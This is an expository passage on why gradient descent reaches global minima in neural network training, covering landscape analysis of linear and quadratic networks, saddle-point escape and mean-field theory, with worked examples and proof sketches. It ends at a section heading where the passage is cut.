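# Landscape analysis and mean-field theory: two ways to prove that neural networks reach global minima

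## What it means for training to find a global minimum

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to make the function fit a set of examples, and the loss measures how badly it still fits. For nearly every network of practical interest, the loss is a non-convex function of the parameters, so its graph can have several dips, some lower than others. A method that only moves downhill could therefore get stuck in a dip far above the lowest one. Yet gradient descent, the downhill method behind most training, often reaches a global minimum, where the loss is as low as possible. Mathematicians have tried to prove why in two ways. Landscape analysis studies the shape of the loss, especially at points where its slope is zero. Mean-field theory studies very wide networks and treats their neurons as a distribution that changes during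 training.

### A network, its loss and gradient descent

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function that forms a weighted sum of the entries of its input x, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). A two-layer network combines m such neurons, each with an outer weight of its own:

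f(x) = (1/m) [a_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x)]

The number m is the width. If x has d entries, so does each inner weight vector w_j, and the network has m(d + 1) parameters. The formula omits the added constant, which loses no generality as long as one entry of x always equals 1. The factor 1/m changes how the neurons move during training when m is large, and mean-field theory depends on it. It does not restrict which functions the network can represent, since larger outer weights can offset it.

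Suppose a network f is trained on n examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i. With squared error, the empirical loss is half the average of (f(x_i) − y_i)² over these examples. The population loss is the same quantity averaged over the whole distribution that produced them. A low empirical loss does not guarantee a low population loss, and theorems about training concern one or the other. Theorists often prefer the population loss because, for Gaussian inputs, it can reduce to a formula in the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. Below, F_m denotes the loss of a network of width m, with the kind of loss specified where it matters.

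Gradient descent starts from a parameter setting θ, usually random, and repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇F_m(θ). The gradient ∇F_m(θ) points in the direction of steepest increase, and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from one or a few examples at a time. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, assume that training never reuses an example, so each step follows, on average, the gradient of the population loss.

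Many proofs replace the discrete steps with gradient flow, the limit of vanishing step size, in which θ moves continuously with velocity −∇F_m(θ). The loss then falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it never rises, and it stops falling only where the gradient is zero. If F_m were convex, any such point would be a global minimum. However, Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) note in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* that the usual losses are convex in the outer weights when the inner weights stay fixed, but not in the inner weights. A zero gradient therefore does not prove that training has reached a global minimum.

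### Places where the gradient vanishes

A critical point is a parameter setting at which the gradient of the loss is zero. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest possible loss. A local minimum is a setting whose loss is no higher than that of any other setting in some neighbourhood of it, and it is spurious if its loss is higher than that of a global minimum. A saddle is a critical point with settings of both lower and higher loss arbitrarily close to it.

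Saddles differ in how easy they are to leave. A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, means that the loss curves downward along the corresponding direction. A strict saddle is a critical point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. The function x² − y⁴ has a non-strict saddle at the origin, because its curvature there is 2 along x and 0 along y, even though the function decreases along y. A loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the parameters) is benign if it has no spurious local minima, but a benign landscape may still have non-strict saddles.

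### The smallest example

Take one neuron with no nonlinearity, outer weight a and inner weight b, and one training example with input 1 and label 1. The network's output is ab and the loss is

F(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2

The loss (ab − 1)²/2 is, up to the factor 1/2, the simplest example in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) of a non-convex problem whose local minima are all global. Its gradient, ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a), is zero only where ab = 1 or a = b = 0. The points with ab = 1 form a curve with two branches, and each is a global minimum because the loss there is zero. At a = b = 0 the loss is 1/2.

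At the origin the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are +1 and −1. The eigenvalue −1 corresponds to the direction a = b. At a = b = t the loss is (1 − t²)²/2, which is lower than its value of 1/2 at the origin for small nonzero t. The eigenvalue +1 corresponds to the direction a = −b, where the loss is (1 + t²)²/2. The origin is therefore a strict saddle. Every other critical point is a global minimum, so the landscape is benign with strict saddles. It is still not convex, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both global minima and the saddle halfway between them has a higher loss.

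Under gradient flow on this loss, a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(1 − ab), so their difference c = a² − b² stays constant. This is an instance of what Peyré (2026), in *Mean field conservation laws*, calls balancedness. The product p = ab moves with velocity (1 − p)√(c² + 4p²). Whenever c is not zero, the distance between p and 1 therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−|c|t), and training converges to the curve ab = 1. If c is zero, the outcome depends on the start. From a = b ≠ 0 the flow still reaches a global minimum, though from a = b = ε with ε small it first spends a time of about log(1/ε) near the saddle at the origin. From a = −b it converges to the origin. The line a = −b has zero area, so a random start misses it with probability one.

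Finite steps complicate this picture. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, found the exact critical step size for this loss. With s = a² + b² at the start, it is the smaller of 1 and 8/(s + √(s² − 16(ab − 1))). From almost every start, gradient descent converges to a global minimum below that value and to no minimum above it. Starting at (3, 3), the formula gives 1/4. At exactly that step size the first update leads to (−3, −3), the next one back to (3, 3), and so on for ever; with larger steps the iterates blow up. (At step size 1/8 the first update lands exactly on the saddle, which is why the theorem covers only almost every start.)

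The step size η has a limit of 1 because the curvature across the valley at a minimum is a² + b², which is at least 2 when ab = 1, and steps overshoot by a growing amount once η times the curvature exceeds 2. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (Moon, 2026) shows that for η between 1 and √5 − 1 (about 1.24), gradient descent from almost every start in an explicit region settles into a cycle between two points, neither of them a minimum. Training fails in these cases even though the landscape is as good as a non-convex landscape can reasonably be.

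### Five claims under one phrase

The statement that training finds a global minimum can stand for any of five claims:

1. The loss has no spurious local minima.
2. If training converges, its limit is a global minimum.
3. Training does converge, and its limit is a global minimum.
4. Training gets there in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the quantities that set the size of the problem, such as d, n and the number of layers.
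5. Training gets there at a realistic width, one that a network in actual use could have.

The absence of spurious minima is a property of the loss alone. It does not imply that if gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. For example, gradient flow on (ab − 1)²/2 converges to a saddle when it starts on the line a = −b. The reverse implication also fails, because a loss may have spurious minima that no trajectory from the chosen starting points reaches.

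Sun and colleagues split the difference between the final training loss and the global minimum into two gaps, one from the final loss to the loss at the limit of an infinitely long run, and one from that limit to the global minimum. A conditional theorem closes the second gap but not the first, and the limit may not even exist. Sun and colleagues give the example (xyz − 1)², a loss without spurious local minima, where the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k) go to infinity as k grows while the loss decreases towards 1. Gradient flow cannot follow this path, because it keeps x² − y² constant, but the landscape result does not rule it out for other descent methods.

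The same caveat applies to much of the mean-field literature. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) proves for a broad class of infinitely wide models that if gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. The paper acknowledges that convergence itself remains an assumption.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. Suppose ab is replaced by a product of k factors, which amounts to a network with k layers of one linear neuron each, and every factor starts at 1/2. The gradient with respect to one factor contains the product of all the others, so it is tiny at the start. Gradient flow needs a time of roughly 2^(k−2)/(k − 2) to get near the minimum, or about six trillion units for k = 50. This start is artificial, but *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves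 that standard random starts also lead to convergence times exponential in depth. Peyré (2026), in *Training (very) deep ResNets*, describes a related case for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The loss in that case is exactly solvable and its local minima are all global, but its saddles become extremely flat as depth grows.

The remaining condition is width, and it is often the most demanding. One family of theorems proves convergence with a rate by making the network so wide that its parameters barely move during training (the lazy regime). When Sun and colleagues surveyed these results in 2020, the required width was often a polynomial in the number of training examples n, of order at least n². For a million examples, that means something like a trillion neurons in a layer. Mean-field guarantees can require even more. According to *Gradient Descent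 on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the existing ones need exponential width for ReLU networks that must match a target network of several neurons.

All of the last four claims hold together in one restricted setting. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) treats networks without an activation function, which compute a matrix product. It assumes that the loss as a function of that matrix satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, meaning that its squared gradient norm is at least 2κ times its excess over the minimum. If the initial weights are independent with variance σ², the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4σ²κt). Almost the same rate holds with high probability when the width is proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs, and gradient descent with small enough steps also converges.

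Even here, reaching a global minimum depends on the initialization. Zhang and Peyré give an example of a network with two inputs and two outputs. All its neurons connect the first input to the first output, and their contributions cancel, while the target connects the second input to the second output. Every neuron then has zero gradient, so gradient flow never changes the weights. A random initialization with variance σ² in every direction rules this out. The result is complete, but it covers only networks that represent linear functions.

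### Absent or avoided

In 2018, Mei and colleagues asked the question behind both research programmes: if stochastic gradient descent reaches a global optimum, is that because there are no bad local minima, or because training somehow avoids them?

Landscape analysis began as an attempt to prove that spurious local minima are absent. It works at finite width, with the actual parameters. The usual argument shows that the loss has no spurious local minima and that every saddle is strict, then applies a general theorem that gradient descent, with small steps or added noise, does not get stuck at strict saddles. For nonlinear networks, the first two steps require classifying all critical points, and Mei and colleagues object that such calculations are delicate and sensitive to the exact choice of model. The result of Li and colleagues shows how much work even a small case takes. They train a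 network of two ReLU neurons on Gaussian inputs to fit a sum of two ReLU neurons whose directions form an angle of at most 90 degrees. They prove that every critical point of the population loss with both weight vectors nonzero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. They then needed a separate analysis of the trajectory, because from a small start both neurons first turn towards the bisector of the two target directions, come close to a saddle there, and only later separate. The argument fails at its first step for networks that do have spurious minima, as some wide networks do.

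Mean-field theory is better suited to proving that training avoids bad limits. The output of a two-layer network depends only on which neurons are present and in what proportions, so a very wide network can be described by a distribution μ of neurons, with a loss F(μ). For squared error F is convex in μ, but convexity alone does not prove that training reaches a global minimum. Mei and colleagues explain why by comparing the neurons to particles in a gas. Gradient descent moves each neuron continuously, so mass cannot vanish from one region and reappear in another, and the neurons may be unable to follow a descent direction that convexity provides. The proofs have to show that this constraint never traps the distribution permanently. In the version by Petit and colleagues, the initial distribution covers the whole parameter space, so some neurons always start where their weights would grow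 without bound if training settled near a non-optimal distribution. That growth contradicts convergence, which rules out every non-optimal limit but does not show that a limit exists.

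## Networks in which every local minimum is global

Landscape analysis has its cleanest theorems for networks without an activation function and for two-layer networks whose activation function squares its input. In both cases the output depends on the weights only through a matrix, and the loss is a convex function of that matrix. The loss is not convex in the weights, because the weights are factors of the matrix. The theorems show that this factoring creates saddles but, under certain conditions, no local minima that aren't global.

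### What a benign landscape amounts to

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, define a second-order critical point as one where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Every local minimum of a smooth loss is such a point, and so is every non-strict saddle. A benign landscape with strict saddles is therefore one in which every second-order critical point is a global minimum. (Papers in this field usually count local maxima among the saddles.)

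This claim is stronger than benignity alone, but it is often easier to prove because the proof reduces to algebra. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero and that no direction has negative curvature, then derives global optimality. Neither claim guarantees that the loss at the global minimum is low. For example, a linear network trained on data that follow a curve can have a benign landscape and still have a high loss at its global minimum.

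### Two linear layers

A two-layer linear network with q outputs computes f(x) = ABx, where the m × d matrix B holds the inner weights and the q × m matrix A holds the outer weights. The function f depends only on the product AB, which has rank at most m. The d × n matrix X contains the training inputs, and the q × n matrix Y contains the labels.

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described every critical point of the squared error for such networks, taking q = d and m ≤ d. They assumed that XXᵀ is invertible, which holds when no input feature is a linear combination of the others on the training set. The best linear fit to the labels is then unique. They also assumed that the matrix

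Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ,

which is the covariance matrix of that fit's predictions up to a constant, has d distinct positive eigenvalues. Distinct eigenvalues keep the list of critical points short, since a repeated eigenvalue would allow a continuum of equivalent eigenvectors.

Under these assumptions, each critical point with A and B of full rank corresponds to a choice of m eigenvectors of Σ. The network computes the best linear fit and projects it onto the span of the chosen eigenvectors. Its squared error, summed over the examples, is the trace of YYᵀ minus the sum of their eigenvalues. Choosing the eigenvectors with the m largest eigenvalues gives the global minimum. Every other choice gives a saddle, and the critical points of lower rank are also saddles.

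Suppose, for example, that the labels equal the inputs, that Σ has eigenvalues 9, 4 and 1, and that the width is 2. A network that uses two of the eigenvectors has error 1, 4 or 9, depending on which one it leaves out. The critical point with error 4 uses the eigenvectors for 9 and 1. Turning the eigenvector for 1 by an angle t towards the unused eigenvector for 4 changes the error to 4 − 3 sin² t. The error curves downward at t = 0, so this critical point is a strict saddle. The global minimum projects the inputs onto the two directions of greatest variance, as principal component analysis does.

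In *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks*, Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved that if X has full row rank, the squared error of a two-layer linear network has no spurious local minima and every saddle is strict, for any labels and any width. Baldi and Hornik had made much stronger assumptions and did not study the curvature at saddles in general. Because the 2018 result places no condition on the labels, it covers those produced by a linear teacher whose hidden layer is narrower than its output. Requiring Y to have full row rank would exclude this case.

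### Linear networks of any depth

A deep linear network computes W_L⋯W_1x. Baldi and Hornik stated that their description carries over to several hidden layers, but gave no proof. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that with squared error, at any depth and any widths, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. The theorem assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that q ≤ d, and that Σ has q distinct eigenvalues.

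With squared error and an invertible XXᵀ, one can solve the zero-gradient equation for W_1. The whole network is then the best linear fit followed by a projection, as in the two-layer case. The proof uses the distinct eigenvalues to show that, where the curvature is non-negative, this projection keeps the top eigenvectors, unless the residuals are already uncorrelated with the inputs. The full rank of XYᵀ handles networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the output, for which the projection must remove nothing.

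In the remaining case, the product W_{L−1}⋯W_2 has lost rank. Kawaguchi perturbs the matrices one at a time by arbitrarily small amounts, without changing the loss, until the product of all the matrices has enough rank for the other cases to apply. This step requires a true local minimum, not just a second-order critical point. With three or more weight matrices, some saddles are not strict, such as the point where every matrix is zero.

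Later proofs made weaker assumptions. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (Lu and Kawaguchi, 2017) assumes only that X and Y have full row rank. It compares the deep problem with a shallow one, which is to minimise the squared error of RX over all matrices R whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer. Every local minimum of the deep problem has the same loss as a local minimum of the shallow problem, and every local minimum of the shallow problem is global. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) reduces the deep case to the two-layer case for any convex differentiable loss.

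*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) removed all assumptions on the data. It requires a convex differentiable loss and hidden layers at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. The proof is short for two layers with d ≤ q and m ≥ d.

Let R(W) be the loss as a function of the product W = AB, let D be its gradient at W, and suppose that (A, B) is a local minimum. The gradients with respect to A and B are both zero, so DBᵀ = 0 and AᵀD = 0. If B has rank d, then DBᵀ = 0 implies D = 0. Otherwise, because m ≥ d, some unit vector u in the hidden layer satisfies uᵀB = 0. For any vector z with q entries, replacing A by A + tzuᵀ leaves AB and the loss unchanged, so for small nonzero t the new point is still a local minimum. Its gradient with respect to B is therefore also zero, and subtracting AᵀD = 0 leaves t·u(zᵀD) = 0. This holds for every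 z, so D = 0. Since R is convex and its gradient at W is zero, W minimizes R, and (A, B) is a global minimum.

For deeper networks, Laurent and von Brecht repeat this step layer by layer. The width condition guarantees that the vector u exists and that the product can equal any matrix. The proof uses convexity only in its last line. The loss must be differentiable, as a small counterexample shows. Suppose a network has one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs (p, r), with the loss |p| + max(1 − r, 0), whose minimum is 0. At B = 0 and A = (1, 0) the loss is 1. Nearby, at B = ε and A = (1 + α, β), it is 1 + |ε|(1 + α) − εβ, which is at least 1 whenever |β| ≤ 1 + α, so the point is a spurious local minimum.

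### Quadratic activation and the redundant neuron

Squaring is the simplest nonlinearity for which a comparable theorem holds. Let σ(z) = z², fix every outer weight at 1 and drop the factor 1/m. Since (w·x)² = xᵀwwᵀx, the network computes

f(x) = xᵀMx, with M = w_1w_1ᵀ + … + w_mw_mᵀ.

The output is linear in the d × d matrix M, so any loss that is convex in the output is a convex function R(M) of M. Let G be the gradient of R at M. For squared error, G is the average of (f(x_i) − y_i)x_ix_iᵀ over the training examples.

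*On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (Du and Lee, 2018) proves that when m ≥ d, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, for any data set and any twice differentiable convex loss. The proof builds on earlier work on matrix factorisation. A compact version has four steps and starts from a point with zero gradient and no negative curvature.

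1. **Zero gradient.** The gradient of the loss with respect to w_j is 2Gw_j, so Gw_j = 0 for every neuron.
2. **A zero neuron.** Suppose that one neuron has weight vector 0. Moving it to tu, for any direction u, adds t²uuᵀ to M and changes the loss by t²uᵀGu plus terms of order t⁴. Since no direction has negative curvature, uᵀGu ≥ 0 for every u.
3. **A redundant neuron.** No neuron has to be exactly zero. If the weight vectors are linearly dependent, there are coefficients c_j with c_1w_1 + … + c_mw_m = 0 whose squares sum to 1. Moving every w_j to w_j + tc_ju again adds exactly t²uuᵀ to M, so again uᵀGu ≥ 0.
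4. **Global optimality.** Let M′ be the matrix of any other network, with weight vectors w′_j. By convexity, R(M′) ≥ R(M) + tr(GM′) − tr(GM). The term tr(GM) is the sum of the w_jᵀGw_j, which is zero by step 1. The term tr(GM′) is the sum of the w′_jᵀGw′_j, which is at least zero by step 2 or 3. Hence R(M′) ≥ R(M).

If m > d, the weight vectors are always linearly dependent and the proof is complete. If m = d, they might be independent, but then they span the whole space, so Gw_j = 0 for every j implies G = 0, which also gives global optimality. Weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, does not change the argument, because the penalty equals (λ/2)tr(M) and is linear in M.

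Du and Lee also treat networks with m < d, provided that m(m + 1)/2 > n. They add a tiny random quadratic penalty to the loss. If the weight vectors at a local minimum were independent, a certain d × d matrix, which depends on the n residuals and the random penalty, would have to map m independent directions to zero. This imposes m(m + 1)/2 conditions, and only the n residuals can vary to meet them, so the weight vectors are almost surely dependent. Some neuron is therefore redundant, and the four steps apply. For 5,000 examples, 100 neurons are enough, even if the inputs have 1,000 entries. The guarantee is for the modified loss, but its minimisers are nearly optimal for the original loss when the penalty is small.

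With all outer weights equal to 1, the network cannot produce a negative output. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, instead fix the outer weights so that at least d are positive and at least d are negative, which requires a width of at least 2d. If the weight vectors of either group span the space, zero gradient gives G = 0 directly. Otherwise both groups have dependent weight vectors, and step 3 gives uᵀGu ≥ 0 for every u from the positive neurons and uᵀGu ≤ 0 from the negative ones. Together these also give G = 0, so in both cases the point is a global minimum.

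This version also gives the value of the minimum. G = 0 means that the matrices x_ix_iᵀ, weighted by the residuals, sum to zero. For almost all inputs with d ≤ n ≤ d(d + 1)/2, these matrices are linearly independent, so every residual must be zero. With d = 100, a network of 200 neurons can fit up to 5,050 examples exactly, whatever the labels.

Strict saddles alone don't bound the running time, because the negative curvature could be arbitrarily slight. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove a bound in a narrower setting, with Gaussian inputs, labels from a quadratic teacher, and n between roughly d log d and d². In that setting, any point with a small enough gradient and almost no negative curvature has a loss close to zero, and known algorithms find such points in polynomial time.

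The widths in these theorems are sufficient but seem far from necessary. In one experiment with quadratic activation, 100 examples and d = 20, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues ran gradient descent from ten random starts for each of ten random teachers. On their fitted curve, the chance that all ten starts reached a global minimum passed one half at about 5.5 neurons, where the network has about as many weights as examples.

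Results for fixed outer weights may not hold when those weights are trained. Sun and colleagues report that a single squaring neuron with a trainable outer weight can have a spurious local minimum. With input and label both 1, the loss is (aw² − 1)²/2. At w = 0 and a = −1 the loss is 1/2, and it is never lower nearby because the output aw² is zero or negative. The same can happen with more neurons, since no small change lowers the loss if every inner weight is zero, every outer weight is negative and every label is positive. Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020), in *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks*, prove that quadratic networks can have spurious minima. They add that training can escape them easily if m ≥ d and the network also receives the norm of each input as a regressor.

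### Why the proof stops at ReLU and sigmoid

Step 3 depends on the derivative of z² being linear. For a general activation σ, moving every w_j to w_j + tc_ju changes the output at first order by

t(u·x)[c_1σ′(w_1·x) + … + c_mσ′(w_m·x)].

When σ′(z) = 2z, the bracket equals 2(c_1w_1 + … + c_mw_m)·x, which is zero. For ReLU, σ′ is 0 or 1 depending on the sign of w_j·x, and the bracket is generally nonzero. More than d weight vectors are still linearly dependent, but this no longer makes the neurons redundant.

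Step 2 still works for ReLU. Suppose that a neuron's inner and outer weights are all zero. Changing its inner weights to tu and its outer weight to s adds stσ(u·x) to the output, for any direction u and with either sign. At a local minimum, the product of the residual and any ReLU neuron's output must therefore average to zero over the training examples, and by convexity no ReLU network has a lower loss. But the argument lacks a guarantee that a network of modest width has such a neuron. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) studies ReLU networks with weight decay and finds a favourable landscape only once the width exceeds 4 times the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n − 1, i) for i from 0 to d − 1. For 100 examples with 10 entries each, that is nearly eight trillion neurons, compared with ten in the theorem for quadratic activation.

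Step 2 also fails for sigmoid networks. A sigmoid neuron with zero outer weight contributes nothing, whatever its inner weights are, but a small move can test only inner weights close to the current ones. Reaching a distant direction u takes a large move, and a large move can lower the loss even at a local minimum. A ReLU neuron whose weights are all zero can turn in any direction with a small move, because scaling its inner weights scales its output.

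Step 4 also needs a replacement, because no d × d matrix determines the output for ReLU and sigmoid. The output is instead linear in the distribution μ of neurons, the starting point of mean-field theory.

### Whether these models are too special

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, argue that the absence of spurious minima is specific to linear networks. They prove that spurious minima appear for almost all realistic data sets when the activation has slope 1 for negative inputs and 1 + ε for positive ones, for any ε > 0. Because an arbitrarily small nonlinearity can create spurious minima, theorems that rule them out in linear networks are weak evidence about strongly nonlinear ones.

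A different objection, from Sun and colleagues, is that the theorems for linear networks with squared error hold at every width, so they cannot explain why practitioners find that wide networks train well and narrow ones do not. A linear network can also represent only what a single matrix can, and Baldi and Hornik already pointed out that standard eigenvector algorithms solve its training problem better than gradient descent. The quadratic theorems do depend on width, but Du and Lee acknowledge that practitioners rarely use quadratic activations. They respond that stacks of quadratic layers can simulate higher-order polynomial networks and sigmoid networks. This response concerns only what such stacks can represent, and the theorem covers only one hidden layer.

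Kawaguchi draws the narrower conclusion that, because a deep linear network has no spurious minima, those in a deep nonlinear network arise only from adding the nonlinearity. This is consistent with the result of Yun and colleagues. It also rules out one plausible cause of spurious minima, since multiplying many weight matrices together is not enough by itself to create them.

There is also some evidence that training reaches global minima in cases the proofs do not cover. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues repeated their experiment with softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU, using 100 examples and d = 10. With 13 or more neurons, every run reached a global minimum, though this does not rule out spurious minima elsewhere in the landscape.

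### Designed losses and the spin-glass model

In *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, Ge, Lee and Ma (2017) changed the loss instead of the network. They considered Gaussian inputs and a teacher with at most d neurons, non-negative outer weights and linearly independent inner weight vectors. In this setting, they found that minimising the ordinary population loss amounts to decomposing several low-rank tensors at once. They constructed a different objective whose local minima are all global and all recover the teacher's parameters, and proved that stochastic gradient descent on it learns the teacher. The construction relies on the Gaussian inputs and does not explain why gradient descent on the ordinary loss works.

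An older and once influential argument made a weaker claim about much more realistic networks: that the local minima of a large network are nearly all good, though not all global. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, started from the fact that the output of a deep ReLU network is a sum over paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes its input entry times the product of the weights along it, provided that every neuron on the path is active. They then made four simplifications:

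- Every path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network many paths share one.
- Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the input.
- The network has far fewer distinct weights than connections, and they occur evenly across it.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

The loss then becomes a random polynomial on a sphere. This function is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins, and physicists had already worked out where its critical points lie. For large networks, the lowest critical values lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band shrinks exponentially with network size. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent ends in this band. They also proved that finding the global minimum gets harder as the network grows,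 but considered this unimportant because a global minimum often overfits.

They called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and Kawaguchi showed that these assumptions remove both the labels and the activation function from the simplified loss. Without the labels, the loss has the same value whatever the network is supposed to learn. Kawaguchi used weaker forms of only two of the original assumptions to prove that every local minimum is global. But that proof averages the output over random activations before computing the loss, and the averaged network is linear, so the result is the theorem for linear networks again. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) extends the spin-glass argument to general activations and several outputs, under assumptions taken from the original argument or closely modeled on it.

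Choromanska and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations of real networks, where the independence assumptions fail. Large networks may therefore have many nearly equivalent minima, even though the derivation does not prove it.

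## Escaping saddle points, and how long it takes

Even in a benign landscape with strict saddles, a proof that training succeeds must show that gradient descent escapes the saddles in a reasonable time. General theorems show that gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle, but they don't bound the time it takes, and they don't cover the non-strict saddles of linear networks with three or more weight matrices. Below, N is the number of parameters and F is the loss.

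### Why a random start misses strict saddles

Each step of gradient descent with step size η on F(θ) = (λ_1θ_1² + … + λ_Nθ_N²)/2, where some of the λ_i are negative, multiplies θ_i by 1 − ηλ_i. For small η, this factor is between 0 and 1 when λ_i is positive and greater than 1 when λ_i is negative. Descent therefore converges to the saddle at the origin only if every coordinate with negative λ_i starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random start.

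Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues extended this argument to general functions in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016). Let g(θ) = θ − η∇F(θ) be the map for one step, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of the gradient, so that the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. The proof has four steps.

1. At a strict saddle with Hessian H, the derivative of g is I − ηH. Each negative eigenvalue of H gives it an eigenvalue above 1, so g pushes points away in that direction.
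2. The stable manifold theorem, a classical result on dynamical systems, then provides a neighbourhood of the saddle and a smooth surface through it. Any sequence of iterates that stays in the neighbourhood for ever lies on the surface. The surface has fewer than N dimensions, so its volume is zero.
3. If η < 1/L, no two points have the same image under g. Suppose that g(θ) = g(φ). Then ‖θ − φ‖ = η‖∇F(θ) − ∇F(φ)‖ ≤ ηL‖θ − φ‖, which forces θ = φ. The inverse of g is also differentiable, so it maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume.
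4. A run that converges to the saddle must reach the surface after some finite number of steps. The starts that do so after k steps have zero volume by step 3, and so does the union of these sets over all k.

The conclusion that gradient descent converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero depends on the following premises, most of which are hard to justify for neural networks.

- F is twice continuously differentiable. ReLU networks violate this, and *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (2022) treats shallow ReLU networks separately.
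- The gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant L, and η < 1/L. For the loss (ab − 1)²/2 no constant works on the whole plane, because the Hessian has a² and b² on its diagonal. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) needs the bound only on a region that descent never leaves.
- The start is random and its distribution has a density.
- There are at most countably many saddles. Matrix products violate this, since replacing A by AG and B by G⁻¹B leaves AB unchanged and so turns one saddle into a continuous family. The 2016 extension removes this premise by covering such a family with countably many neighbourhoods.
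- The iterates converge. The theorem is trivially true when they do not.

Without the limit on the step size, gradient descent can converge to a saddle from a region of positive area. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a function of two variables that equals −4u + v² for u < −2 and u² − v² for −1 < u < 1, with a smooth join in between. At step size 1/2, every start with u between −3 and −2 moves to (u + 2, 0) and then exactly to the saddle at the origin, whatever the value of v. The second derivative in v is 2 for u < −2, so L is at least 2 and the step size is not below 1/L.

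Lee and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for convergence. The first is that the set of points below any given loss is bounded. They expect most loss functions to satisfy this, but (ab − 1)²/2 does not, because it is zero along an unbounded curve. The second is that the iterates stay bounded and F satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality, which means that near a critical point with loss F_0, the gradient's length is at least a constant times |F − F_0|^α for some α < 1. All analytic functions satisfy the inequality, including the polynomial losses of linear and quadratic networks, so for these networks it remains only to show that the iterates stay bounded. The exponent α also determines how fast the iterates finally approach their limit. For α ≤ 1/2 the distance to the limit shrinks geometrically, and for larger α it may shrink only like a power of the number of steps.

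These rates do not bound the time spent near saddles beforehand. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the avoidance theorem to methods such as mirror descent and block coordinate descent, but it does not bound that time either.

### How plain descent can take exponential time

A single strict saddle usually delays gradient descent only briefly. Near the saddle of u² − v², with step size 1/4, each step halves u and multiplies v by 3/2. Starting from v = 10⁻⁶, gradient descent leaves the neighbourhood after 35 steps, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/v, where v is the starting value. The delay is long only if gradient descent starts extremely close to the saddle's stable surface or far up a slope that leads towards the saddle. On the slope −4u + v², each step of the same size adds 1 to u and halves v, so gradient descent started at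 distance R reaches the saddle with v of order 2^(−R) and needs about 1.7R further steps to escape.

Du and colleagues make the escape time compound by placing many saddles in sequence. Their function has 2^N symmetric local minima at points (±c, …, ±c), and gradient descent has to pass close to N saddles of the form (±c, …, ±c, 0, …, 0), fixing one more coordinate at each. While it is leaving one saddle, the coordinates it needs to escape later ones shrink towards zero, so it gets closer to each new saddle than to the one before and takes longer to escape.

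At the rates above, a coordinate that shrinks by half at each of T steps and then grows by a factor of 3/2 per step takes about 1.7T steps to return to its original size. The total time therefore multiplies by about 2.7 at every saddle, and after 20 saddles it is more than 100 million times the time at the first.

The theorem holds for starting points drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]^N and extends to Gaussian starting points. The function's bounds and Lipschitz constants grow at most polynomially in N. Plain gradient descent with any step size up to 1/L stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in N. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) obtains a similar slowdown with only two variables. Neither function is the loss of a neural network, so these results refute a general claim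 about gradient descent but don't show that network training is slow.

### Adding noise when the gradient is small

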